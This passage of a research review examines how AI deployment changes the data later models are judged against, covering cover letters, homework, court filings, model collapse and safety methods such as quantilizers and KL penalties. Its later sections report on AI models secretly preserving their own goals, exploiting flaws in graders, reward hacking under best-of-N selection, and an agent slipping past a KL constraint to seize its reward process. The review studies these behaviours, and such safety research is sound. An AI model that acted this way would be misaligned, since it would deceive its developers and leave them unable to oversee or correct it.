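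Trivedi and colleagues argue for this view but don't measure how quickly patterns break down, and their argument applies to some patterns more than others. An agent that learns to predict a compressor's electricity use won't change how much it uses, but suppliers' willingness to give credit might change, because suppliers can notice who takes advantage of it. The physical facts in a purchasing log should therefore stay reliable for longer than the same log's record of how other people responded.

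Trivedi and colleagues also warn that when many people and systems adapt to one another, they can settle into different lasting arrangements, some much worse than others. Small differences in timing or scale may determine which one a society ends up with. A model can be stable in a bad arrangement, so stability alone doesn't show that deployment went well.

### Cover letters

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used its internal records of 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They asked whether employers could learn anything about a worker from a letter tailored to the job, and whether they still could after ChatGPT's release.

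A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they engaged with the job post. Effort was measured as the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application. Before ChatGPT, that time averaged about a minute and a half, and workers who spent longer wrote letters with higher scores and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the letter but not the effort behind it. An increase of one standard deviation in the score improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was about $150.

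By spring 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was worth only about $15. The score no longer predicted a five-star job, although the time spent on the application still did. The later sample had fewer rated jobs (1,659, compared with 8,185) but was large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Letters written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, and among the AI-written letters, more time spent was associated with a lower score.

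Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool on 19 April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Access made letters match the job posts more closely. Across the two job categories they studied, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, which suggests that employers had started to discount well-matched letters in general. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings instead, and the link between ratings and callbacks grew 22% stronger.

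Other explanations account for some of this. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not have caused the whole change, and the 52% fall compares the whole market before and after, with no unaffected market as a control. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, applications per job also more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so employers may have read letters less carefully. But careless reading wouldn't explain why the letters stopped predicting who did good work. The spread of scores also widened, so the letters hadn't simply become too alike to tell apart.

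The harm to employers is less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but their simulation assumes that letters reveal nothing. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed during the five months after the launch. Employers could use past ratings, which a first-time job seeker elsewhere wouldn't have.

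Evidence from outside Freelancer.com is similar, though the effects vary. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight to.

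An AI recruiter kept close to the hiring decisions of 2021 and 2022 would favour well-matched cover letters, as employers did then. Like the buyers' habit of asking for 5% off, this would match the record but no longer work. Cui and colleagues found that employers began to discount these letters within a month of the tool's launch, so by then the recruiter would have been imitating a habit employers were already dropping.

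### Homework

Schools have long treated a student's homework as evidence of what the student can do. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. A change that affected all mathematics teaching should show up in both kinds of problem.

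In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for ten-year-olds. On a separate placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

Relative to graph problems, the odds of a student answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance with a supervisor and a 74% chance without one. Before chatbots, a designer could have treated supervised and unsupervised scores as rough measures of the same ability, but they now move in opposite directions.

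Such a reversal is hard to explain by a weaker intake of students or a change in the curriculum. The size of the supervised fall is uncertain, however. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers didn't observe anyone using AI, and the students who took the test under supervision may have differed from those who didn't. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

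Students were also paying for answers before chatbots existed. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 196% rise in requests to the homework site Chegg in five subjects from spring and summer 2019 to the same months of 2020, when the pandemic had moved exams online. Unsupervised work was therefore already an imperfect measure, so isolating AI's effect requires a comparison over time. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.29 between homework and midterm scores in a third-semester calculus course, against about 0.50 in business calculus. It attributes the weak correlation to AI, but without figures from earlier years, the difference could come from the courses.

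Universities have begun to respond. According to *What exam scores can and cannot prove*, Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 in spring 2026. The shift away from take-home exams should make new marks better evidence of ability, but it also makes them harder to compare with old ones, because part of any change in marks will come from the new form of exam.

### Court filings

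*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil filings in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.3% before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% after it, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. The share had been rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and then began to rise by three points a year. The increase remained after adjusting for the pandemic, the district and the type of case.

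The timing fits AI use, but other changes since late 2022 could have contributed. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from two categories where the rise was especially large. These signs appeared in 13.9% of the complaints written without a court form, after allowing for false alarms. But the increase in plaintiffs without lawyers accounts for about 35% of recent filings. The two figures cover different sets of cases and are only roughly comparable, but either the test misses a good deal of AI drafting or AI explains only part of the increase.

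The flagged complaints contained more legal citations than the others, and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. A court that wanted to sort its growing caseload with a model trained on older complaints would have to check whether citations still meant what they used to, because a chatbot can now supply in seconds what once took a layperson considerable work to find.

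### Scientific prose

Journal editors face a similar problem with polished writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 and used the wording of abstracts to detect help from a language model. For preprints posted from 2023 on, they checked which had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by the end of the period. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

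This doesn't show that AI help made the papers worse. Researchers with weaker results may have relied on AI more, and the detector can miss AI text that authors have edited heavily. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), based on 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. Whatever caused the reversal, editors can no longer rely on complex prose as a sign of good work.

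Scientific writing as a whole seems to have changed much less. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of the 14,484 words they tested, 796 surged after 2022, but most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued with few detectable breaks. Hubarava and Ineichen, by contrast, had found that the drift in abstracts shifted after November 2022. The results may differ partly because Bekkerman and colleagues used whole papers, where the surging words are about half as common as in abstracts.

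Their result is compatible with the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked the complexity of the prose, while Kusumegi and colleagues compared the prose with reviewers' opinions of the work. Average complexity can stay on its old trend while complex writing goes from a good sign to a bad one in a growing share of papers. An editor who monitored only the text of submissions would see little change and might keep treating complex writing as a sign of good work.

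## What happens when AI output becomes training data?

Suppliers, freelancers and students changed the data by responding to AI systems. A deployed model can also change the data without anyone responding to it, when people file or publish its output and a later model trains on it. Many entries in the refrigeration company's newer log are drafts that an assistant wrote and an employee approved with a click. Roughly a quarter of web pages now contain AI-generated text.

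Training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, in which models lose rare cases and eventually variety. Rare cases are important in a reference distribution because designers use it to distinguish unusual things people sometimes do from things they never do.

### Copying a copy

Suppose the delivery times in the company's records follow a normal distribution (a Gaussian, or bell curve) with variance σ². An analyst takes n of them and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The analyst then discards the records, draws n new times from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those times, and keeps repeating the process.

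The best-fitting mean is the sample's own average, and the best-fitting variance is the average squared distance from it. A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so these squared distances come out too small. The shortfall is σ²/n on average, which is how much the sample's average itself varies around the true mean. One round therefore leaves an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ², and t rounds leave

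E[σ²(t)] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ²

When n is 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. When n is 1,000, about 90% is left after the same number of rounds. The fitted mean also drifts, because each round adds random sampling error. Its expected squared distance from the starting point equals the variance lost so far. After 100 rounds with n at 100, the mean is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

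Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shortfall but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and even if that factor averages 1, the product of many such factors tends to shrink. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. The average over many chains stays at σ² only because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

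For the same reason, the 37% figure understates the typical loss of variance. It is an average over chains, and in the median chain only about 13% of the variance remains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single chains instead of averages, since a developer of large models can't afford to train the whole series many times.

Rare cases can disappear much sooner. Suppose one of the 2,000 purchases on file shows a buyer phoning a supplier's bank before paying. A model that copies the frequencies exactly gives this a chance of 1 in 2,000. If the company generates 2,000 new records from the model, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phone call, and then the next model gives it no chance at all. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing it rises to 84%. An agent held to the last model by a KL penalty would then face an infinite penalty for making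 the call, although a careful buyer once made it. (Language models give unseen text a small probability, so for them the penalty would be large but finite.)

Imperfect models also make the opposite mistake of assigning probability to events that never happen. If the true data form two separate humps and a developer fits a single bell curve, the curve may peak in the empty gap between them. Later models then learn this error as if it were real data. A base policy at the end of such a chain could be too strict about rare human conduct and too lenient about machine errors.

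### The early experiments

The experiments that made model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write another 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

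The researchers measured perplexity on real articles, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. It fell from 115 to 34 when the model trained on real text, then worsened over the generations that trained on artificial text. The damage was minor when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data.

The text itself deteriorated more visibly. When prompted with a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the original model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

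Part of this narrowing came from beam search, the method Shumailov and colleagues used to generate text, which keeps only highly probable continuations and so discards variety at every step. They suspected that repeated phrases explained the decline, but when they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

### Keeping the old data

In these chains, the original data largely or entirely drop out after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one arm of the experiment, the next model trained only on the newest collection, and in the other it trained on all the collections so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original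 stories, so even the "real" data were AI output, but the comparison needs only a fixed starting point.)

When new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original stories rose with each round, for every model size. By the eighth round, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated instead, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers ran another version in which the synthetic collection grew at the same pace but without the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement.

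A simple case shows why. Suppose each round fits a straight line to some points, and the next round's points are that line's predictions plus fresh random noise. If the first fit has an expected squared error of E, then after t rounds the error is

replacing: E × t

accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds 1.645 E

After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. Under accumulation, the batch from round i is 1/i of the pool when it enters, so its noise moves the fit only 1/i as much. Squaring that gives 1/i², and the sum of these terms converges to π²/6. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, round i contributes 1/i instead, so the multiplier is 2.93 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

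The delivery times benefit in the same way. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result that *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) derived for pooled normal data. With 100 samples a round, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, however long the chain runs. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) extends such results from averages to individual chains and shows that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

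Accumulating data does not preserve everything, however. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photos of celebrities' faces. With accumulated data, the models kept producing both men and women but apparently stopped producing faces with glasses or accessories, and their error rose slowly. Developers may also be unable to train on a growing pool of data. When Kazdan and colleagues trained each generation of models on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance declined slowly.

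### How much fresh human data is enough?

Those chains receive no human data after the start, whereas people keep writing for the web. The difficulty is that nobody can reliably separate their writing from AI text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out what happens when a developer pools both without telling them apart. They assume normally distributed data and a model that the developer refits to the whole pool each round. Let r(t) be the real share of the batch that arrives in round t, and w(t) that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted distribution approaches the true one exactly when

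r(1)w(1) + r(2)w(2) + r(3)w(3) + … = ∞

Each term is the fraction of the pool made up of real data added in that round. If all batches are the same size, w(t) is about 1/t. A constant real share of 1% then gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough for the model to recover the truth eventually. The real share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough. If it falls in proportion to 1/log t, the sum is still infinite and the model recovers the truth, but if it falls in proportion to 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains permanently. Without any new real data, the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the original sample.

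But the error can take a very long time to shrink. If more than half of each batch is real data, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data, though from a higher level. Below half, it shrinks much more slowly. To halve the squared error, a developer needs 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about a million billion times as much if 1% is. If the estimates that AI text makes up 35% to 50% of new web pages and articles are right, the web is close to the point where this slowdown begins.

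The same threshold determines how useful an AI-text detector would be. If less than half the text is AI-generated, perfect detection improves accuracy by a limited factor, however much data the developer collects, but above half the benefit keeps growing with more data. In one calculation with a million samples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, the unfiltered pool was about a thousandth as informative as the real samples within it. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. The generator improved with every proportion of real pictures they tried, but when a large share was synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

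Developers can also filter AI output by quality, keeping whatever most resembles a trusted sample. Qiao and colleagues show that this can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. They considered institutions, such as hospitals, that can each check synthetic records only against their own patients. If each round keeps the samples closest to some local ideal, the variance falls to zero even though all the data accumulate, because the filter removes whatever the local sample lacks. Their references were narrow rather than old, but an old reference should similarly remove anything new. If the refrigeration company kept only new records that resembled how its buyers behaved in 2019, it would discard their responses to offers that expire in forty seconds.

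Whether training on synthetic data leads to collapse depends on where the data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that lack a stable source to every model downstream of them.

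### What counts as collapse?

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define the term differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. These include any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented cases.

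Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Even Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about normal distributions combines two effects. The mean wanders, which makes the distance from the original distribution grow without limit, while the variance, whose loss gave collapse its name, shrinks.

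Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the replacement setting, because older web data remain available after a model is trained. They expect the errors of large models to stay bounded, because developers collect more data each time and filter them better. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers aren't independent, but Turgeman and Tirer's results are consistent with them. Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, where they argue that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse that is nearly impossible to reverse. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models improved while the AI share of the web rose.

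Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. When a chain resamples D records each round, the number of rounds until only one kind of outcome remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. For web-scale data, that is trillions of model generations. For a log of 2,000 purchases with 20 equally common responses, it is about 6,000 rounds. But the phone call to the bank had an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect models to lose some rare cases, but they can't say how many or how fast.

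Their objection is also weaker when the reference is made of actions. A company may delete its logs after a few years because of privacy rules, or retrain its base policy on only the latest year. Thomas and colleagues' experiments support using only recent records, which often predicted the next year better than the whole archive. If most of the latest year's entries are approved drafts, the company is close to the replacement setting.

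### When the world moves as well

The main results on collapse measure how far a model strays from a fixed original distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested every generation of models on the original stories, and Turgeman and Tirer keep the true mean fixed. Shumailov and colleagues stress that collapse can happen without any change in the world. But a reference distribution should describe what people do now, so old data can be unsuitable even if it records past behavior perfectly.

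Suppose the true mean rises by one unit per round and every batch is entirely fresh human data. A designer starts with a batch centred on 0 and adds ten more, centred on 1, 2 and so on up to 10. If every record counts equally, the pool's average after 10 rounds is 5 while the true mean is 10, and the gap keeps growing by half a unit per round. This would not count as collapse under any of the theorems, since the data are all real and varied.

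The pool is too varied. If each batch has a standard deviation of 1, the pool's is 3.3, because it mixes the habits of eleven different periods. A familiarity check based on the pool would rate conduct at 10, which is normal today, as unusual as conduct at 0, which people gave up long ago, because both are 5 units from the pool's average.

AI output makes the lag worse because a model fitted to the pool reproduces the pool's old average in the next batch. The table gives the lag after ten rounds if the latest model generates the rest of each batch. The designer fits that model to all batches so far in the middle column, and to only the latest batch in the last column.

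| Human share of each new batch | Lag, keeping everything | Lag, latest batch only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |

Turgeman and Tirer's criterion implies that a model trained on all batches so far will converge to a fixed truth if half of each batch is human data. If the truth instead moves by one unit per round, the model's lag grows by two thirds of a unit per round in the long run. A model trained only on the latest batch settles at a lag of one unit.

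Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, found similar forgetting in image generators that train on a mixture of fresh data and their own latest output. If a fraction a of the data is fresh, an error made m rounds ago keeps only (1 − a)^(2m) of its original effect. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago keeps 12% of its effect. With 50%, it keeps about a millionth. Their target is also fixed, so forgetting only removes mistakes. When the world changes, forgetting also removes outdated patterns, along with anything worth keeping.

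Discarding old data has a price even when all the data are human, because a smaller sample is noisier. Suppose the designer keeps the last k batches, the mean moves by d units per round, and the average of a single batch has a sampling error of one unit. The expected squared error is then

d²(k − 1)²/4 + 1/k

The first part comes from lag and the second from noise. If d is 0.1, the best choice is six batches, with a squared error of about 0.23. If the world changes ten times as fast, the best choice is two batches, with an error of 0.75. The designer then has less usable data and a worse estimate, even though people produce records at the same rate. A case that turns up once in six batches on average has about a 72% chance of being absent from the last two.

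Keeping old data therefore protects rare cases but makes the reference less current. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by keeping records of physical facts, such as how compressors fail, for longer than records of how suppliers haggle. A model that receives the date of each record could also learn common habits from recent years and rare cases from all years. But this approach would rely on a rare response from 2019, such as phoning the bank, still having the effect it had then.

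### Text about AI

Training data also includes writing about AI, such as news about chatbots, research on how AI might deceive people, and a century of fiction about murderous robots. A model trained on this writing learns to predict how something called an AI assistant would behave, and developers then prompt it to act as one. If the writing mostly describes AI behaving badly, the model may behave badly too.

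Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the main difference between them was the text about AI in their training data. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used lists of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the initial training text. Two more trained on the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as invented news articles, lectures and film plots. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and taking the harmful option in one model's data and the good option in the other's.

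The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the action its developers would not want. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

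| What the model read about AI | Misalignment, covered scenarios | Misalignment, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is much larger than the fall from removing discussion of AI, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The improvement also extended to scenarios that the documents had never described, so it is unlikely to be just memorised answers. The bad examples had a smaller effect, which didn't extend to those scenarios.

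All four models then went through the same training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers from which they learned to prefer the better one. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI scored 9%, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The harm from the bad examples disappeared after this training, and the model that had read them scored better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad conduct is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it.

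The good examples also worked when introduced late in initial training. A model given them only in the last 1% of initial training scored 15.2% after the later training, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The gap after later training may partly reflect what that training covered. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. The later training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common at leading developers. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.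 *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its synthetic documents convinced a model that exploiting flaws in a grading system was compatible with good behaviour, and the model maintained this belief in debate. Training the model to exploit such flaws still made it misaligned more widely, but including the same idea in its prompts during that training largely prevented this.

The difference between the two kinds of training text could matter for an agent penalized for departing from a base policy, even if later training didn't change that difference. Suppose a base policy gives some harmful act a 45% chance. An agent that always commits the act has a KL divergence from that policy of log(1/0.45), or 0.80. If the base policy gives the act a 9% chance, the divergence is 2.41, so the same penalty restrains the agent about three times as strongly. But the stronger restraint comes from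 synthetic documents, written by other models on request, that describe how the designers want an AI to behave, and most of that behavior hasn't happened yet.

The 45% may reflect outdated text about AI. Most of the ordinary text in the experiment came from DCLM, the collection whose pages stop in 2022, so the models had learned what an AI assistant does largely from people who had never used one like ChatGPT. Newer text would include both the everyday help that a billion users now receive and reports of agents breaking into other companies' computers. No one has measured which of these would have more influence.

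## Does staying close to past behaviour keep an agent safe in new situations?

The mathematical guarantees for quantilizers and KL penalties hold even when the reference is old, but they may protect less. A quantilizer's bound limits the agent's harm to a multiple of the harm that the recorded behaviour would do today, which may be far more than it did when it was recorded. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to a model's predictions of what people would do, and those predictions are least reliable in situations missing from the record.

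### The quantilizer's bound

The bound on cost follows from the quantilizer's 1/q limit on how much likelier an action can become than it is in the reference D. Let c(a), which is zero or more, be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the designer left out of the score. Then

average cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × average cost under D

Taylor proved this bound, and MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

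Suppose the refrigeration company sets q to 0.1 and assigns a cost of 1 to any purchase that ends in fraud. If 2 of the 2,000 purchases on file would end that way, the average cost is 0.001 and the bound is 0.01. The agent's expected cost reaches the bound when both bad purchases are among the 200 with the highest expected savings.

Now suppose fraudsters have learned to pose as the kind of supplier the buyers used to trust, so that 100 of the same 2,000 purchases would end in fraud today. The average cost is 0.05 and the bound is 0.5. The inequality still holds, but it now allows fraud in up to half of the agent's purchases. If the bad purchases were spread evenly through the file, the agent's cost would be only 0.05. But fraudsters have a strong incentive to make their offers look cheap, which would put those offers in the top tenth.

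Raising q doesn't solve the problem, because even plain imitation, at q = 1, has a loss of 0.05, five times the old bound. A designer who calculated the bound from 2019 to 2022 outcomes would need today's outcomes to discover that it had changed.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Carey shows what happens if an action can also have hidden benefits of up to c. A low average cost in the record may then conceal large harms that large benefits offset, and the quantilizer might pick the harmful actions and miss the beneficial ones. The worst-case hidden loss, which was k/q, becomes

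k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With k at 0.001, q at 0.1 and c at only 0.02, this is 0.19 instead of 0.01. If hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a flawed score. In one task, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop forward without falling. Agents that maximised the flawed score did badly at the real aim in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Conditions were favourable because the games worked the same way for the agents as they had for the human players.

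### Many decisions in a row

If the harms from separate purchases add up, the bound for each purchase also applies to the total. With a bound of 0.01 per purchase, a thousand purchases could include ten frauds on average. But some harms come from a combination of decisions, and for those the bound weakens very quickly.

Suppose the buyers spread their orders evenly among ten suppliers, and one supplier is always the cheapest. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 buys from that supplier every time. Each order is only ten times as likely as it was under the buyers, but they would have given that supplier ten orders in a row only once in ten billion tries, whereas the agent always does. If the other nine suppliers then close the company's account, the company depends on a single source. The buyers' habits had prevented this without a written rule.

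The company could instead rank whole sequences of ten orders and choose from the best tenth. This restores the factor of ten, but 2,000 purchases make only 200 separate sequences, and a sequence from 2019 is unlikely to suit ten new orders. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Developers of language models often use best-of-N, a relative of quantilization in which they draw N responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than N times as likely as before, so N corresponds to 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how the true quality of the chosen response changes as selection becomes stricter. In the case that worries designers, quality rises up to a threshold and then falls, because the chosen response is increasingly likely to be one that the score overrates.

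*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same tendency in models that control robots. One remedy, tested with 75 candidate actions, was to choose at random among several high-scoring ones, favouring those with the highest scores. At some settings, this raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 to 9 percentage points over the base policy's 43.8%. Most of the gain disappeared when the choice was too close to random. The best setting depends on where the score is wrong, so a designer would probably have to find it again after the world changed.

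*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of any response that is atypical of the base policy, because scores are least reliable for such responses. That makes sense while the base policy is up to date. If it is stale, a sensible reply to a new kind of offer would lose points for being unusual, while the request for 5% off would keep its full score.

### Why an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

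Cohen and colleagues asked how far an agent would have to depart from an ideal imitator to pursue reward by any means. Their imitator is Bayesian. It gives each hypothesis about how people choose actions a starting weight, then raises the weight of those that predict the records well. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

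Take any program H that predicts the refrigeration company's buyers well. A second program, H′, behaves exactly like H until a supplier makes an offer that expires within a minute, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. H′ is longer than H because it has to describe the event and the reward. If this takes 30 extra bits, H′ starts with about a billionth of H's weight.

No offer in the records expired within a minute, so H and H′ predicted every recorded decision equally well, and the records leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. Every other hypothesis has a similar twin. When the first offer that expires within a minute arrives, the twins together hold at least a billionth of the imitator's total belief, so the imitator must give at least that much probability to the buyers suddenly maximising reward, although no real buyer would do so.

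The optimising agent can take advantage of this. Whatever reward-maximising behaviour it chooses, the imitator gives that behaviour at least a billionth of the probability that the agent does. The KL divergence is therefore at most 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this. For any target v below the highest achievable expected reward, some policy exceeds v while its divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below

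K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, E is the new event and U is the reward. The third term is the K of the target v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. This term is the hardest to interpret, but the policy's designer can choose v to make the product simple. The constant d is the length of the code that searches for a good policy.

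Switching to reward maximisation adds at most 20.8 nats over the agent's whole future, however long it continues. By comparison, the agent in the earlier payment example, which paid in advance half the time, accumulated 1.61 nats with every payment and would pass 20.8 nats after thirteen payments. The total for switching stays limited because the agent's actions become part of the history from which the imitator predicts. After a few reward-maximising actions, the imitator assigns a higher probability to further ones. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the total penalty for switching is at most 2.1 points of reward, which an agent with a long deployment ahead could easily recover.

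The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it or that it would be harmful. To argue that it would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues rely on a separate argument that a capable agent could get near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that rewards it. The result applies most directly to agents that work for long periods with a continuous memory, because if an agent's history is wiped after each short task, the switch would count against it again every time.

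Replacing KL divergence with another measure could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a 1% cap on this distance, the agent can give 1% probability to an act that no person would ever commit. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the reference matches people perfectly. KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the reference gives no probability, but an open-minded imitator gives some probability to almost everything.

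### More records and more surprises

The number of recorded decisions doesn't appear in the bound. A company with a million purchases on file gets the same limit as one with 2,000, except that more of the simple events have already happened in the larger file. If the file includes offers that expire within a minute and how buyers responded to them, the twin whose predictions change when such an offer appears has already predicted badly and lost its weight. The agent would then have to wait for a different event.

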